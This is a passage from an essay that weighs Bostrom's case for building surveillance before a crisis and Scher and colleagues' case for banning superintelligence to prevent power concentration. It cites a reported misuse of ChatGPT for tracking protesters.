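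This is a strong argument against giving a single world authority control of the High-tech Panopticon. Someone could accept it in full and still support inspectors who visit reactors or chip factories on behalf of many governments, because it applies less strongly to them. It also does not address what would happen if nobody built a surveillance system in advance.

Bostrom's reply depends on the answer to that question. He argues that a careful, well-intentioned system that a government builds in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis. If there is a 20 per cent chance this century of a crisis that leads to hurried mass surveillance, and half of such systems become totalitarian, waiting carries a 10 per cent risk. A system built earlier could also become totalitarian in a crisis. If that happened in a fifth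 of crises, it would add a risk of 4 percentage points, so building early would be safer only if the system's chance of becoming totalitarian in ordinary times stayed below about 6 per cent for the whole century.

Nobody knows whether a government could achieve that. The reply gives a good reason to prepare before a crisis, but preparing need not mean making everyone wear a camera. A country that already has DNA screening, an appeals tribunal and legal limits on data use can expand or rely on them after an attack, and may be less likely to improvise. Bostrom would answer that such partial measures could fail against an unexpected black ball. He also thinks even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to prevent devastation.

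Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to control AI hardware centrally, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because, if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A ban, they say, would allow time to create institutions that could prevent this.

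Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would obey whoever built it. If it would obey nobody, the case for the ban rests on the risk of extinction instead of tyranny. The comparison also leaves out intermediate policies, such as licensing several competing developers under public supervision. It does not apply to other technologies either. An engineered virus, for example, would not give its maker lasting control of a country, although the resulting emergency might give someone else that control.

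The draft would also leave existing AI models running, and these can already help governments watch their citizens. Hussain reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for identifying human rights demonstrations on social media. A ban on superintelligence could prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power through it, but it would do little to stop governments from using existing models against the ban's critics.
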